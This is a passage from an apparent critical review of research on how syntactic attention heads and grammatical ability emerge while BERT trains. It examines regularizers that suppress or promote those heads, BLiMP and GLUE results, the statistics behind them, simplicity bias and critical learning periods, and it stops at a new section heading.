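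The check is more convincing for attention than for BLiMP. The relative likelihood is continuous, but it flattens out when the two sentences differ a lot. When the log difference improves from −6 to −5, the relative likelihood rises only from 0.002 to 0.007, so steady progress on badly wrong pairs would be almost invisible until the difference came near zero. Plotting the log difference would avoid this problem. Chen and colleagues also describe $p$ as a probability for the marker that opens the input, not as the pseudo-log-likelihood behind their accuracy score, so the two curves may differ in more than the threshold.

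The steep drop in loss is the best reply to the thresholding objection, because the loss is an average of log probabilities on ordinary text and has no threshold. Something about the model's predictions clearly changes suddenly, though the drop does not show that grammatical ability in particular arrives suddenly.

Another worry concerns the horizontal axis. If the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, happened to move them much further per step during this window, a gradual change could look abrupt when plotted against steps. The schedule for the learning rate is an unlikely cause, because it changes direction at step 10,000 and the jump comes well after that. To exclude other causes, Chen and colleagues replotted the curves against three measures of how far training had progressed, where $w_t$ stands for all the weights at step $t$:

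| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Size of the weights | $\lVert w_t \rVert_2$ |
| Distance from the starting point | $\lVert w_t - w_0 \rVert_2$ |
| Length of the path travelled | $\sum_{i=1}^{t} \lVert w_i - w_{i-1} \rVert_2$ |

The jumps remain on all three measures. The path length could only be estimated by adding up straight lines between saved checkpoints, which underestimates the distance because it leaves out any wandering in between. If the weights wandered much more than usual during the jump, the true path would be longer there and the change less abrupt than it appears in the plot. The other two measures don't have this problem because each uses either the weights at a single checkpoint or a comparison with the starting weights.

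The MultiBERTs, which Chen and colleagues did not train for this study, offer a partial check on the findings. In the five runs with intermediate checkpoints, UAS rises early and levels off within the first 20,000 steps. BLiMP appears to rise in the same period, and the loss falls much more slowly afterwards. This confirms that syntactic attention forms early in other BERT-base runs, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show whether it forms suddenly or before grammatical ability. A steady climb over 20,000 steps would look the same as a jump at step 15,000 if no checkpoint was saved in between.

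The timing also does not seem to be a fixed property of BERT-base. Chen and colleagues followed largely the same procedure as the MultiBERTs, but the change came somewhat later and their models were slightly worse.

Other researchers have argued that abrupt changes in training may mostly result from poorly chosen settings that make optimization unstable, and Chen and colleagues accept that their jumps might disappear with a better architecture or optimizer. Replotting a run against path length shows that the network did not simply move faster during the jump, but it doesn't show what would have happened with a different optimizer. Testing that would require repeating the training with other settings and saving checkpoints often. The three baseline runs use the same settings and differ only in their seeds, so they show only that the jump is repeatable under those conditions. The amount of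 training data also matters, as Catteau and colleagues reported in November 2026 for a smaller BERT.

### Order in time and dependence

Chen and colleagues conclude from the sequence that syntactic attention "precipitates" grammatical behaviour. They compare it with a chess task from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Only large models could find a checkmate move, but models had been getting steadily better at proposing legal moves well before that. The creators of the test suggested that finding checkmate depends on being able to propose legal moves.

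The comparison with chess is of limited help because the rules of chess require a checkmating move to be legal, while no rule requires a model to have syntactic attention heads to do well on BLiMP. To score "These patients do respect themselves" above its ungrammatical counterpart, a model needs some way of relating "themselves" to "patients". It could do so by combining many heads that each carry a little of the information, or by passing the information through intermediate words. Neither method requires a head whose largest weight falls on the grammatical parent.

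There are at least two other ways to explain the order. One is that the attention heads and the better grammatical judgements have a common cause. Several things besides UAS improve at the structure onset, including most GLUE scores. Chen and colleagues also cut short fragments out of ordinary documents, hid one token in each, and found that the model's predictions improved abruptly at the structure onset for fragments of every length they tried. Perhaps the model had learned to make better use of nearby words in general. This could produce heads that link grammatical partners, many of which are neighbours, and could also improve the model's judgements on BLiMP without that improvement depending on the heads.

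The other explanation is that the two scores differ in sensitivity. UAS counts only the best heads, so it can rise as soon as a few heads have specialised. BLiMP accuracy changes only when the probabilities of whole sentences change enough to reverse the model's preference between them. If heads and predictions improved together, UAS could still rise before BLiMP accuracy. The continuous versions of the scores reduce this concern but do not remove it, because they also measure different things on different scales.

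Repeating the run with more seeds would not show whether the syntactic heads are necessary for the later rise in BLiMP accuracy, because a common cause would produce the same order every time. Among the fully trained MultiBERTs, those with higher UAS are not reliably better at BLiMP, which is another reason for caution. The order does show that the heads can form before BLiMP accuracy rises. To test whether the later rise depends on the heads, Chen and colleagues had to prevent them from forming, and the resulting models had lower BLiMP scores.

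## Training with syntactic attention suppressed or promoted

To keep syntactic heads from forming, Chen and colleagues added what they call a syntactic regularizer to the training loss. This term raises the loss when a model puts attention on a word's grammatical partner. With the opposite sign, it rewards that attention by lowering the loss. They trained one group of models with the penalty and another with the reward, each throughout training, and compared both with the baseline.

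### The syntactic regularizer

For each pair of grammatically linked words, the training program searches all 144 heads for the largest attention weight from the first word to the second. It then searches for the largest weight in the other direction, which may come from a different head, and adds the two:

$$\gamma(i,j) = \max_{h}\, \alpha^h_{ij} + \max_{h}\, \alpha^h_{ji}$$

The new loss is the ordinary loss on hidden words plus the sum of these values over the set $D$ of all linked pairs in the input, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$:

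$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j) \in D} \gamma(i,j)$$

A positive $\lambda$ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one promotes it.

The invented weights for Heads P and Q on "Dogs chew old bones", used earlier to calculate UAS, also work here. If the model had only those two heads, the values would be:

| Linked pair | Largest weight, dependent to parent | Largest weight, parent to dependent | $\gamma$ |
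|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, chew | 0.80 (Head Q) | 0.20 (Head P) | 1.00 |
| bones, chew | 0.75 (Head P) | 0.30 (Head P) | 1.05 |
| old, bones | 0.80 (Head Q) | 0.40 (Head Q) | 1.20 |

The sum is 3.25, so a $\lambda$ of 0.001 adds 0.00325 to the loss. The 0.70 weight from "chew" to "old" in Head Q adds nothing, because those two words are not linked.

The formula uses only the largest weight over all heads, so a model cannot avoid the penalty by moving a strong link from one head to another. It can lower the penalty by spreading the link across many heads, since twenty heads that each give the parent a weight of 0.1 incur the same penalty as one head that does so. The penalty therefore discourages concentrated attention between grammatical partners, but a suppressed model could still gather a little syntactic information from each of many heads.

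The penalty on a full input is much larger than in the example. A sequence of 512 tokens might contain 450 words and punctuation marks in 20 sentences. All of them except the 20 roots have a parent, which makes 430 linked pairs. If $\gamma$ averaged 1, a $\lambda$ of 0.001 would add 0.43 to the loss. Chen and colleagues plot the average largest weight on a grammatical neighbour in their baseline runs, and it stays below about 0.4. Since $\gamma$ adds two such weights, the real penalty is probably no more than about 0.34. That is substantial, but still much smaller than the baseline's loss of 1.77 at step 100,000. Training can remove almost all of the penalty, because it would be less than 0.002 for a model that spread its attention evenly over the 512 tokens.

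This estimate uses the formula as printed, with a plain sum over pairs, and assumes that $\lambda$ was 0.001 in the full-length runs. Chen and colleagues state that value only for runs in which they lifted the penalty partway through training. They may well have used it for full-length suppression too, but they give no value for promotion.

### Where the parses come from

The regularizer requires a grammatical analysis of the training text, which is far too large for people to annotate. Chen and colleagues parsed Wikipedia automatically with spaCy, a language-processing program. These parses contain mistakes, so the penalty sometimes falls on the wrong pair of words or misses a real link.

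They trained on books as well as Wikipedia, but they mention parsing only Wikipedia. They may have parsed the books too, trained on them without a penalty, or left them out of the regularized runs. This matters because books made up about a quarter of BERT's original training text. If they trained on the books without a penalty, the suppressed models could still develop some syntactic attention from them, and the results would understate the effect of complete suppression. If they left the books out of the regularized runs, those models would differ from the baseline in training text as well as loss.

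The parses also give the regularized models grammatical information that ordinary masked training does not provide. This matters most for promotion, because a promoted model that scores well on UAS has partly learned to imitate spaCy. Its score is therefore not comparable with that of a baseline model that developed the same attention from plain text.

### Effects on prediction, GLUE and BLiMP

The regularizer changes attention as intended. UAS rises earlier in the promoted models than in the baseline, and it shows no clear onset in the suppressed models. BLiMP accuracy also shows no clear onset in the suppressed models. The table gives averages over three seeds, with standard errors.

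| Model | Step | Loss on hidden words | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100,000 | 1.77 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.02 |
| Suppressed | 100,000 | 2.02 ± 0.01 | 0.69 ± 0.02 | 0.67 ± 0.03 |
| Promoted | 100,000 | 2.39 ± 0.03 | 0.59 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.01 |
| Baseline | 300,000 | 1.55 ± 0.00 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.75 ± 0.05 |
| Suppressed | 300,000 | 1.76 ± 0.02 | 0.73 ± 0.00 | 0.62 ± 0.05 |
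| Promoted | 300,000 | 2.17 ± 0.04 | 0.63 ± 0.04 | 0.77 ± 0.01 |

Suppression makes the model worse at predicting hidden words. At step 100,000, the typical probability it assigns to the right token is 0.13, compared with 0.17 for the baseline. This difference is many times larger than the standard errors and close to what the estimated penalty implies. Removing syntactic attention raises the prediction loss by 0.25 but lowers the penalty by perhaps 0.3, so the total training loss is lower without it.

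The suppressed model nearly catches up on GLUE between the two checkpoints, rising from 0.69 to 0.73. It does not catch up on BLiMP, where its average goes from 0.67 to 0.62, although the errors are large enough that this decline may be due to chance.

The best comparison in the table is between the suppressed model at step 300,000 and the baseline at step 100,000. They predict hidden words about equally well, with losses of 1.76 and 1.77, and their GLUE scores are 0.73 and 0.74, but the suppressed model gets 62% of BLiMP pairs right and the baseline gets 74%. If the penalty had only slowed learning, the two models should have similar BLiMP scores at similar losses. Instead, the suppressed model learned a way of predicting words that works about as well but helps much less with grammar.

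The GLUE scores warrant some caution because Chen and colleagues don't mention applying the penalty during the extra training that GLUE involves. A suppressed model could in principle develop syntactic attention during that training, although three passes through the labelled examples are probably too few for much to develop. BLiMP tests the model without further training. The GLUE scores may also reflect that most of its nine tasks require little grammar. One task, CoLA, involves judging whether a sentence is acceptable, so its score would be especially informative, but Chen and colleagues publish only the average for the fully suppressed model.

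### How reliable is the gap on BLiMP?

Three seeds are few for measuring a difference in BLiMP scores. Chen and colleagues compare models with a one-sided Welch's t-test, a standard test for two averages whose spreads may differ, and report the gap between 0.74 and 0.67 at step 100,000 as statistically significant. The same test on the table's rounded figures gives a probability of about 0.07 that chance alone would produce so large a gap. Rounding could explain why this is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The gap at step 300,000 is larger but also gives about 0.07, because the errors have grown.

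Those later errors are puzzlingly large. A standard error of 0.05 over three seeds implies that individual runs typically differ from their average by almost 0.09. Yet the 25 finished MultiBERTs, which also differ only in their seeds, all score close to 0.83 or 0.84. Either one of the three baseline runs had become much worse at BLiMP by step 300,000, or the printed error includes differences between BLiMP tests as well as between seeds. The scores of the individual runs would show which explanation is right, but Chen and colleagues don't publish them.

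The MultiBERTs score eight or nine points higher on BLiMP than the baseline does at step 300,000. Some of that gap comes from longer training, but it means that ordinary differences in how researchers train BERT-base can change the score by as much as suppression does at step 100,000. The evidence for a real effect is therefore strongest when the results are considered together. The suppressed models score lower at both checkpoints, their BLiMP curve lacks the sharp rise, and they still do worse on BLiMP than baseline models with the same prediction loss.

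### What promotion does

Promotion has almost the opposite effect. The promoted models predict hidden words better than the baseline at first, but they soon fall behind, and at step 300,000 their loss is 2.17, well above even that of the suppressed models. Their GLUE average is also the lowest at both checkpoints, but they match the baseline on BLiMP. They score 0.77 at step 300,000 and the baseline scores 0.75, but the baseline's error is too large for the difference to be meaningful.

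The suppressed models predict words better than the promoted ones but do worse on BLiMP, so word prediction and grammatical accuracy don't always improve together. This is hard to explain if BLiMP accuracy just follows the general quality of a model.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a model may need only a certain amount of syntactic attention to handle grammar. In the promoted runs, BLiMP accuracy starts to rise sharply after UAS does but before UAS levels off, so the rise does not seem to depend on the heads being fully formed. A threshold would also explain why extra syntactic attention leaves the final BLiMP score unchanged. The evidence for a threshold is indirect, because they did not train models at several regularizer strengths to see where BLiMP accuracy stops improving.

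Promotion probably harms prediction because the reward depends only on attention. Linking "the" to its noun or a comma to its verb increases the reward even if the link doesn't help predict any hidden word. The reward also favours very concentrated attention in both directions, so heads that could have done something more useful may end up tracking syntax instead. This would fit Chen and colleagues' view that syntactic attention competes with other useful ways of predicting words. They base that view on the suppressed models, whose loss starts to fall steeply earlier than the baseline's, and test it further by removing the penalty early in training.

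The damage in the promoted BERT models may come from the strength or form of the reward rather than from syntactic structure itself. Nandi, Manning and Murty (2025), in *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, also add a term to the loss, but they design it to encourage tree structure more gently. They argue that earlier methods of building in syntax either limit what a model can express or increase the computation needed to run it.

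### Is syntactic attention necessary for grammar?

Chen and colleagues conclude that models need syntactic attention to develop grammatical capabilities, but this appears to conflict with their own table. Guessing gives 50% on BLiMP, and the models trained with syntactic attention suppressed score 67% and later 62%, so they have apparently learned some grammar without it.

But a model can score above 50% with very little grammar. One of Warstadt and colleagues' models uses only the frequencies of sequences of up to five words, and it scores 61.2%, almost the same as the suppressed models at step 300,000. The match may be a coincidence, since that model learned from different text and scored sentences differently. Still, familiarity with short word sequences could account for all of the suppressed models' above-chance performance at that step. At step 100,000, they score about six points higher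 than the sequence model, so it is more plausible that they have some grammatical knowledge at that stage.

The average BLiMP score doesn't show how suppressing syntactic attention affected individual constructions. Suppose a model got 95% of pairs right on 20 of the 67 BLiMP sets, where neighbouring words are enough to identify the answer, and 48% on the other 47. Its average would be 62%, and syntactic attention would be necessary for most constructions but irrelevant for the rest. Another model could reach the same average by scoring slightly better than chance on every set, in which case suppression would have weakened its performance on all constructions without eliminating its ability to handle any of them.

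Results from next-word models give good reason to expect such variety. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), in *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, followed the learning curves of small models they trained themselves and of larger public ones. Accuracy on many constructions improved along the usual smooth curve, but on others it rose in an S shape, fell before recovering, or moved erratically. On some test sets, even the large models kept assigning a higher probability to the ungrammatical sentence. Bunzeck and Zarrieß conclude that average curves hide important developments.

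Chen and colleagues break their BLiMP results down by group only for the baseline and for models in which they suppressed syntactic attention for part of training. In the latter, most groups improve or worsen together depending on when the suppression ended, which suggests that the effect is not confined to one or two constructions. The breakdown does not show which constructions a fully suppressed model can still handle.

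"Necessary" is also too strong because the penalty still lets syntactic information travel by other routes, such as many small attention weights or a chain through intermediate words. The BLiMP results suggest that the suppressed models did not use these routes well within 300,000 steps. They might have done so with a different architecture, a longer run or a better optimizer. Chen and colleagues allow for something like this when they write that a model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the capabilities. It is more accurate to say that BERT-base, trained in this way, does not reach its normal accuracy on BLiMP when concentrated attention between grammatical partners is penalized.

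### Does the penalty affect only syntax?

Even given that conclusion, the penalized pairs may matter for some reason other than grammar. Grammatical partners are often neighbours, so penalizing attention between them also penalizes much of the attention between nearby words. In "The dog near the cats chews old bones", four of the seven pairs of neighbouring words have a grammatical link: "The" and "dog", "dog" and "near", "the" and "cats", and "old" and "bones".

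The penalty is a particular problem for heads that attend by position. A head that always attends to the next word is penalized at "old", because the next word, "bones", is its parent. The head cannot limit its attention to unlinked neighbours until it learns which words are linked, so the easiest way to reduce the penalty may be to attend less to neighbours in general. Suppression could therefore also keep BERT's usual previous-word and next-word heads from forming.

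Without them, a model might do badly on BLiMP for reasons mostly unrelated to syntactic heads. Many BLiMP pairs depend on adjacent words, such as "these patients" versus "this patients". A model that has trouble using short-range word order would make mistakes on these pairs even if it didn't need a head that tracks subjects or objects to solve them.

The suppressed models' attention is consistent with this worry. At step 100,000, the nearest words receive most of the attention in the baseline but not in the suppressed models. But this would also happen if the penalty removed only syntactic attention, because so much of that goes to neighbouring words.

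The usual way to separate them is a matched control. For every linked pair in the text, it would instead penalize attention between two unlinked words the same number of words apart. If BLiMP accuracy fell about as far as it does under the original penalty, the loss of attention at those distances would be the cause. If accuracy stayed near 74%, the grammatical links themselves would matter. Chen and colleagues do not describe such a control.

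Building such a control would take some care. The example sentence has four linked pairs of neighbours but only three unlinked ones, so the program would have to draw some unlinked pairs from other sentences or penalize each one more heavily. Grammatical partners also tend to carry more information about each other. For example, "bones" helps predict "chews", but "cats" is almost no help in predicting "old", although the words in each pair are two positions apart. Penalizing informative pairs is likely to damage a model whether or not they are linked, so a second control could penalize unlinked words that predict each other well, such as two words on the same topic.

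### The reply to this objection

Chen and colleagues recognise that their intervention might change something else related to syntactic attention, which might itself affect grammar. They give two reasons to think this problem is limited. First, the regularizer specifically targets the model's internal syntactic structure. Second, the sharp rise in BLiMP accuracy always follows the rise in UAS, even when they use the regularizer to move the rise in UAS earlier or later.

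The claim that the penalty is targeted is only partly convincing. The penalty applies only to attention between grammatically linked words, but it can still affect the model broadly, because training will lower it in whatever way is easiest. Whether the effects are narrow has to be measured, and the change in attention to nearby words gives some reason to doubt that they are.

The evidence from timing is stronger. Moving the structure onset also moves the capabilities onset, which would not happen if BLiMP accuracy improved on its own schedule, so a purely coincidental order is very unlikely. But this does not resolve the objection about nearby words. Lifting the penalty makes positional heads and syntactic heads easier to form at the same moment, so a later rise in BLiMP accuracy could depend on either. Promotion has the same ambiguity, because rewarding attention between grammatical partners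 also rewards a good deal of attention to neighbouring words.

Chen and colleagues claim less here than in their abstract, saying that the results support a connection between grammatical capabilities and syntactic attention "or a closely related structural pattern". This wording fits the evidence. The experiments show that something about concentrated attention between grammatical partners contributes to BLiMP accuracy, but not how much of the contribution depends on grammar and how much on proximity.

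Testing the existing models on different kinds of BLiMP pairs could reduce some of this uncertainty. In some agreement pairs, another noun stands between the subject and the verb, so attention to the neighbouring word is misleading. A general loss of local attention would be a poor explanation if the suppressed models did much worse than the baseline on those pairs but about as well on pairs that adjacent words decide, and a good one if they failed mainly on the latter.

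No published study appears to have repeated the suppression experiment in a masked language model. Catteau and colleagues have since studied how syntactic heads emerge in a smaller BERT, but not what happens when a penalty prevents them from forming. The causal result therefore rests on three seeds of one architecture from one research group. Chen and colleagues released their code, so a replication with a matched control would mainly require computing time for several more BERT-base runs and a new rule for choosing which pairs of words to penalize.

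## Brief suppression and the competing strategy

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training makes BERT worse at predicting hidden words, but suppressing it for only the first few thousand steps temporarily makes BERT slightly better. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that syntactic attention competes with another useful way of predicting words and forms too early in ordinary training.

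### Lifting the penalty partway

In these two-stage runs, the regularizer's constant $\lambda$ is 0.001 up to a chosen step and zero from then on, so the second stage is ordinary masked training. Chen and colleagues tried switching at several different steps and compared the models at step 100,000. Switching at step 3,000 gave the lowest loss. By step 3,000, a model has processed about 0.4 billion of the 13 billion tokens it processes by step 100,000.

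When the penalty is lifted early, UAS jumps sooner than in the baseline and gains more in the 5,000 steps after onset. If the penalty stays on longer, the jump comes later and is smaller, and if it stays on long enough, UAS shows no clear onset.

| Model | Step | Loss on hidden words | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100,000 | 1.77 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.02 |
| Released at step 3,000 | 100,000 | 1.75 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.00 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |
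| Baseline | 300,000 | 1.55 ± 0.00 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.75 ± 0.05 |
| Released at step 3,000 | 300,000 | 1.55 ± 0.01 | 0.75 ± 0.01 | 0.76 ± 0.02 |

Chen and colleagues report only one significant difference between these two models, the loss at step 100,000. They also chose step 3,000 because it gave the lowest value of that loss. Choosing the best of several settings favours one that did well by chance on its three seeds, so the true gain may be smaller than 0.02.

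Even the full 0.02 improvement is small. The baseline's loss falls by 0.22 between steps 100,000 and 300,000, or about 0.02 every 18,000 steps. It probably falls faster early in that period, so brief suppression likely saves fewer than 18,000 steps of training. By step 300,000, the saving no longer shows in the loss. The abstract's claim that brief suppression "can improve model quality" therefore applies only to the earlier checkpoint.

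The two kinds of model may still differ in what they predict. Chen and colleagues compared their outputs with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions $P$ and $Q$ give to the same event:

$$\text{TVD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

The distance between two models' predictions is 0.2 if one gives "chews" a probability of 0.6 and "gnaws" 0.4, and the other gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The average distance between a baseline model and a briefly suppressed one levels off above the average distance between two baseline models. But their internal vectors, by a standard measure of similarity, diverge during the structure and capabilities onsets and later become about as similar as those of two baseline runs.

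Three thousand steps of suppression thus seem to affect the predictions long afterwards, although the average quality ends up the same. But the three baseline seeds form only three pairs, which give only a rough idea of how much ordinary runs differ.

### The early break in the loss

When the penalty stays on throughout, the loss starts to fall steeply at about step 6,000, long before it does in the baseline, though the fall is more gradual. Chen and colleagues call this the alternative strategy onset, because the model must be learning to predict words without relying on concentrated attention between grammatical partners. The fall begins while the learning rate is still rising towards its peak at step 10,000, so the end of that rise cannot be the trigger.

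The effect of lifting the penalty depends on when it happens relative to this break:

- If the release comes well before step 6,000, syntactic attention forms and the model does not suffer on loss, GLUE or BLiMP.
- If it comes after the break is over, UAS never makes its jump. The model is worse than the baseline, but the damage is limited.
- If it comes during the break, the model is the worst of all on every measure.

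The third result holds across nearly all of BLiMP. The model released at the alternative strategy onset has the lowest accuracy on every group of tests except those on ellipsis, the omission of words that a listener can fill in. Results on GLUE are less uniform. Most tasks hardly improve after brief suppression, and after longer suppression, scores decline most clearly on the tasks where they vary least when the extra training starts from a different seed.

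A comparison at step 100,000 is biased against models released late. A model released at step 3,000 has had 97,000 steps of ordinary training by then, whereas one released at step 50,000 has had only 50,000 steps in which to develop syntactic heads. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured every model exactly 50,000 steps after its release. This comparison has the opposite bias, because models released early have had less total training, which makes their loss look relatively worse. The overall pattern was the same in both comparisons, so a shortage of time is unlikely to explain why late release fails.

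The learning rate is an unlikely explanation too. If it is scheduled to fall to zero at step one million, it is still at 91% of its peak at step 100,000, so a model whose suppression ends after the break can still change its weights almost as fast as before.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a model cannot undergo the structure onset after the alternative strategy onset. Competition between the two strategies would explain this. Training strengthens a head only as far as doing so lowers the loss, and a head that links verbs to their objects can lower the loss less once the model predicts many words well by other means. The experiments are consistent with this mechanism but do not measure it directly. A direct test would compare how strongly the loss gradient favors syntactic attention when suppression is lifted before the break and when it is lifted after.

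Competition does not explain why lifting the suppression during the break is worse than lifting it afterwards. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model is fragile while its behaviour is changing fast, and that a bad optimizer step then can do lasting harm. This may have little to do with syntax. Their optimizer, AdamW, scales each update by running averages of recent gradients, which are out of date just after the loss function changes. That could matter more when the weights are already changing quickly. Lifting an unrelated penalty at step 6,000 would test whether any abrupt change to the loss does the same damage.

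### What the suppressed model learns instead

Chen and colleagues describe the alternative strategy as using meaning from a wide stretch of text instead of local grammatical structure. Their main evidence is the test on short fragments with one token hidden. The baseline improves on fragments of every length at the structure onset, but the suppressed model starts improving at the alternative strategy onset, first on the longest fragments and then on shorter and shorter ones.

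A model that relies on topic would behave like this, because a fragment as short as "cats ____ old" has too few words to reveal a topic. The model would have to use the order and grammar of the few neighbouring words.

However, the order might only reflect how unfamiliar short fragments are to the models, which train on sequences of 512 tokens. The shorter a fragment is, the less it resembles the training text, so any model might take longer to do well on it. The baseline could settle this if its gains came in a different order, but its checkpoints are too far apart at the structure onset to tell whether all lengths improved together or in quick succession.

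The suppressed model attends less to nearby words, which is also consistent with a strategy that ignores proximity. But the penalty could reduce this attention regardless of what the model learned instead.

Chen and colleagues contradict themselves on the remaining piece of evidence, the entropy of attention. For a word $i$, the entropy is

$$H_i = -\sum_j \alpha_{ij} \log \alpha_{ij}$$

Attention entropy is low when a few words receive nearly all the attention and high when many words share it. With eight words, the entropy is 2.08 if attention is spread evenly across all of them and 0.69 if it is split evenly between two. Chen and colleagues write in the appendix text that entropy is higher in the suppressed model than in the baseline, and infer that a small number of tokens still receive most of the attention. But in the caption of the accompanying figure, they write that entropy is lower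 and attention sparser.

"Higher" is probably the error, because only low entropy supports the inference in the text. Lower entropy would mean that the suppressed model selects a few tokens for some reason other than position, perhaps their meaning, whereas higher entropy would mean that it averages over much of the passage, which is closer to counting the words present. Higher entropy would also be weak evidence of any strategy, because spreading attention evenly is the simplest way to reduce the penalty.

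A suppressed model could reach low attention entropy without finding the informative words. BERT often puts attention on the separator marker to little effect, and the penalty doesn't apply to this attention because the marker has no grammatical parent. If the entropy calculation includes markers, moving attention there from grammatical partners could lower the result. Recomputing the entropy with and without the markers would resolve both the contradiction and this doubt.

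The fragment test is therefore the best evidence about the alternative strategy. It suggests that the suppressed model learns to use long contexts early in training and short ones late. It is still unknown whether the model does this through topic, a few informative distant words, or some other way.

### Syntactic attention as a simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. It often helps, because simple patterns tend to hold for new data. But it can do harm if a crude rule learned early works well enough that training no longer pushes the network towards a more reliable one.

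Chen and colleagues argue that syntactic attention is harmful when it appears early. They reason that it must be fairly simple because people can interpret it, and that its early appearance crowds out associations that would serve the model better. Suppressing it briefly gives those associations time to form, and the model then has better material from which to build the syntactic heads. More broadly, they conclude that structure people easily recognise may be a bad sign when it appears early in training. They also use this idea to explain why presenting easy examples first rarely helps large models.

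Naomi Saphra, who worked on the study, had run into a similar problem as a student. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she describes training networks on informal social media text. She found that a simple task early in training is "poison when you try to scale up", even though starting with more regular text, such as the *Wall Street Journal*, was a natural approach.

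The timing of the BERT results does not fit the argument well. In the baseline, syntactic heads form at around step 20,000, so at step 3,000 there are hardly any for the penalty to suppress. In those first steps, the penalty must be suppressing something that comes before syntactic attention, possibly a tendency to attend to neighbouring words. Syntactic attention is easy for a linguist to describe, but that does not necessarily make it easy for a network to learn. If simple patterns are those that a network learns first, the alternative strategy seems simpler, because it appears at step 6,000 once the penalty is in place.

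In later work, *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) define "simple" more exactly, ranking patterns by how many tokens they involve at once. Suppose the hidden word follows "bank". If "bank" always makes "loan" more likely by the same amount, the pattern involves two tokens. If it has this effect only when "river" is absent, the pattern involves three, because the effect of one visible word depends on another.

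To see which patterns a model has learned, Rende and colleagues made altered copies of a text that keep only the patterns up to a certain size. They built these copies with networks whose attention weights depend on the positions of tokens but not on the tokens themselves, and which square their values between layers. Such a network with $n$ layers can represent patterns of at most $2^{n-1}+1$ tokens, so two, four and six layers give limits of 3, 9 and 33. Starting from 620 real test passages, they repeatedly hid a token and proposed a replacement drawn from the limited network's predictions. After 20 passes through the text, it reflected what that network could represent.

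They then trained an ordinary four-layer BERT-style model on the original text, a collection of simple short stories called TinyStories, and tested it on the copies at different points in training. They made another copy with an ordinary BERT-style model, which has no such limit.

| Test text | Loss from step 10,000 to 30,000 | Loss from step 30,000 to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns of up to 3 tokens | Little change | Little change |
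| Patterns of up to 9 tokens | Falls | Little change |
| Patterns of up to 33 tokens | Falls | Falls |
| Copy made by a BERT-style model | Falls | Falls |

The model stops improving on the smallest patterns first and keeps improving on larger ones. The same order appears when it trains on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and in a small model that predicts the next word. The five runs behind each BERT curve share the same starting weights, so they do not show how much the order depends on the seed. Rende and colleagues also acknowledge that the altered copies may retain some correlations from the original passages. Still, the results are good evidence that masked models have some kind of simplicity bias.

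A grammatical link joins only two words, but a model usually needs more than those two words to find it. In "The dog near the cats chews old bones", a model has to connect "chews" with "dog" rather than "cats", which depends on "near" and on word order. A strategy based on topic is simpler in Rende and colleagues' sense, because the model can use each visible word as evidence independently of the others. Chen and colleagues compare a model trained with early suppression to one that treats a text as an unordered bag of words.

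On this reading, brief suppression helps because the model learns simple associations earlier, and syntactic heads can then build on them. That would explain why the structure onset comes sooner after release, but it is nearly the opposite of the claim that a simple syntactic pattern crowds out more complex ones. Rende and colleagues did not score attention against grammar, so nobody has yet measured the two strategies on the same scale.

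*Position* (2026), a call for more research on training, points out that the apparent bias towards simple patterns may really be a bias towards frequent ones, which tend to be simple. Syntactic relations such as the one between "the" and its noun are extremely common, so syntactic attention might appear early for that reason alone. In Catteau and colleagues' smaller BERT, though, the four most frequent relations all emerge after about the same amount of training data, so frequency does not obviously determine the order among them.

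*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) supports the broader claim that simplicity bias can be harmful. It compares ordinary gradient descent with sharpness-aware minimization, an optimizer designed to find weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. In its mathematical analysis, sharpness-aware minimization learns the main directions of variation in the data at more even rates, and so has less simplicity bias. The paper gives this as a key reason that transformers trained with sharpness-aware minimization do better on new data. Delaying the simplest patterns may therefore be worthwhile even if syntactic attention is not one of them.

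### A critical learning period?

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) defines a critical learning period, for both animals and artificial networks, as a stage early in development when a temporary deficit has a permanent effect. In the paper's simplified networks, what is learned depends on competition between sources of information, so a source that is missing early can be permanently displaced by another. This closely resembles the competition Chen and colleagues propose between syntactic attention and the alternative strategy.

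In their introduction, Chen and colleagues suggest that the critical learning period ends at the onset of the alternative strategy, because suppressing syntactic attention past that point blocks it in the long term. In an appendix on longer training, they write that the critical learning period "does not continue to hold at scale", because the briefly suppressed model and the baseline are equally good by step 300,000.

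These statements conflict, but they rest on different comparisons. The introduction concerns the harm from releasing a model too late, and the appendix concerns the benefit of releasing it at step 3,000. The benefit could fade while the harm remained. Testing whether the harm is permanent would require following a model released after step 6,000 until step 300,000, and the published results at that step include no such model. The fully suppressed model can't be used instead because its penalty never ends.

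Some of the confusion may come from a looser use of the term. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025), which proposes a way to find these periods during training, describes them as early stages after which many training methods give little or no further benefit. Brief suppression fits that description at step 100,000, since it helps only if it ends early. Under the stricter definition, the evidence shows an effect that lasts for tens of thousands of steps but doesn't establish whether it is permanent.

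Language models do not generally lose the ability to learn as training continues. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, trained models on one language and introduced a second at different points. Late exposure did not produce the disadvantage seen in human learners. The disadvantage appeared only when the researchers added a regularizer partway through training that made the model less able to change.

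Late second-language learning may differ from the case of BERT's lost syntactic heads because the model has more left to learn. A model first trained on a second language late predicts it badly, so its loss is high and there is strong pressure to change. A BERT whose suppression ends after step 6,000 already predicts English fairly well by other means, so forming syntactic heads would improve its predictions much less.

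## Why the change is sudden

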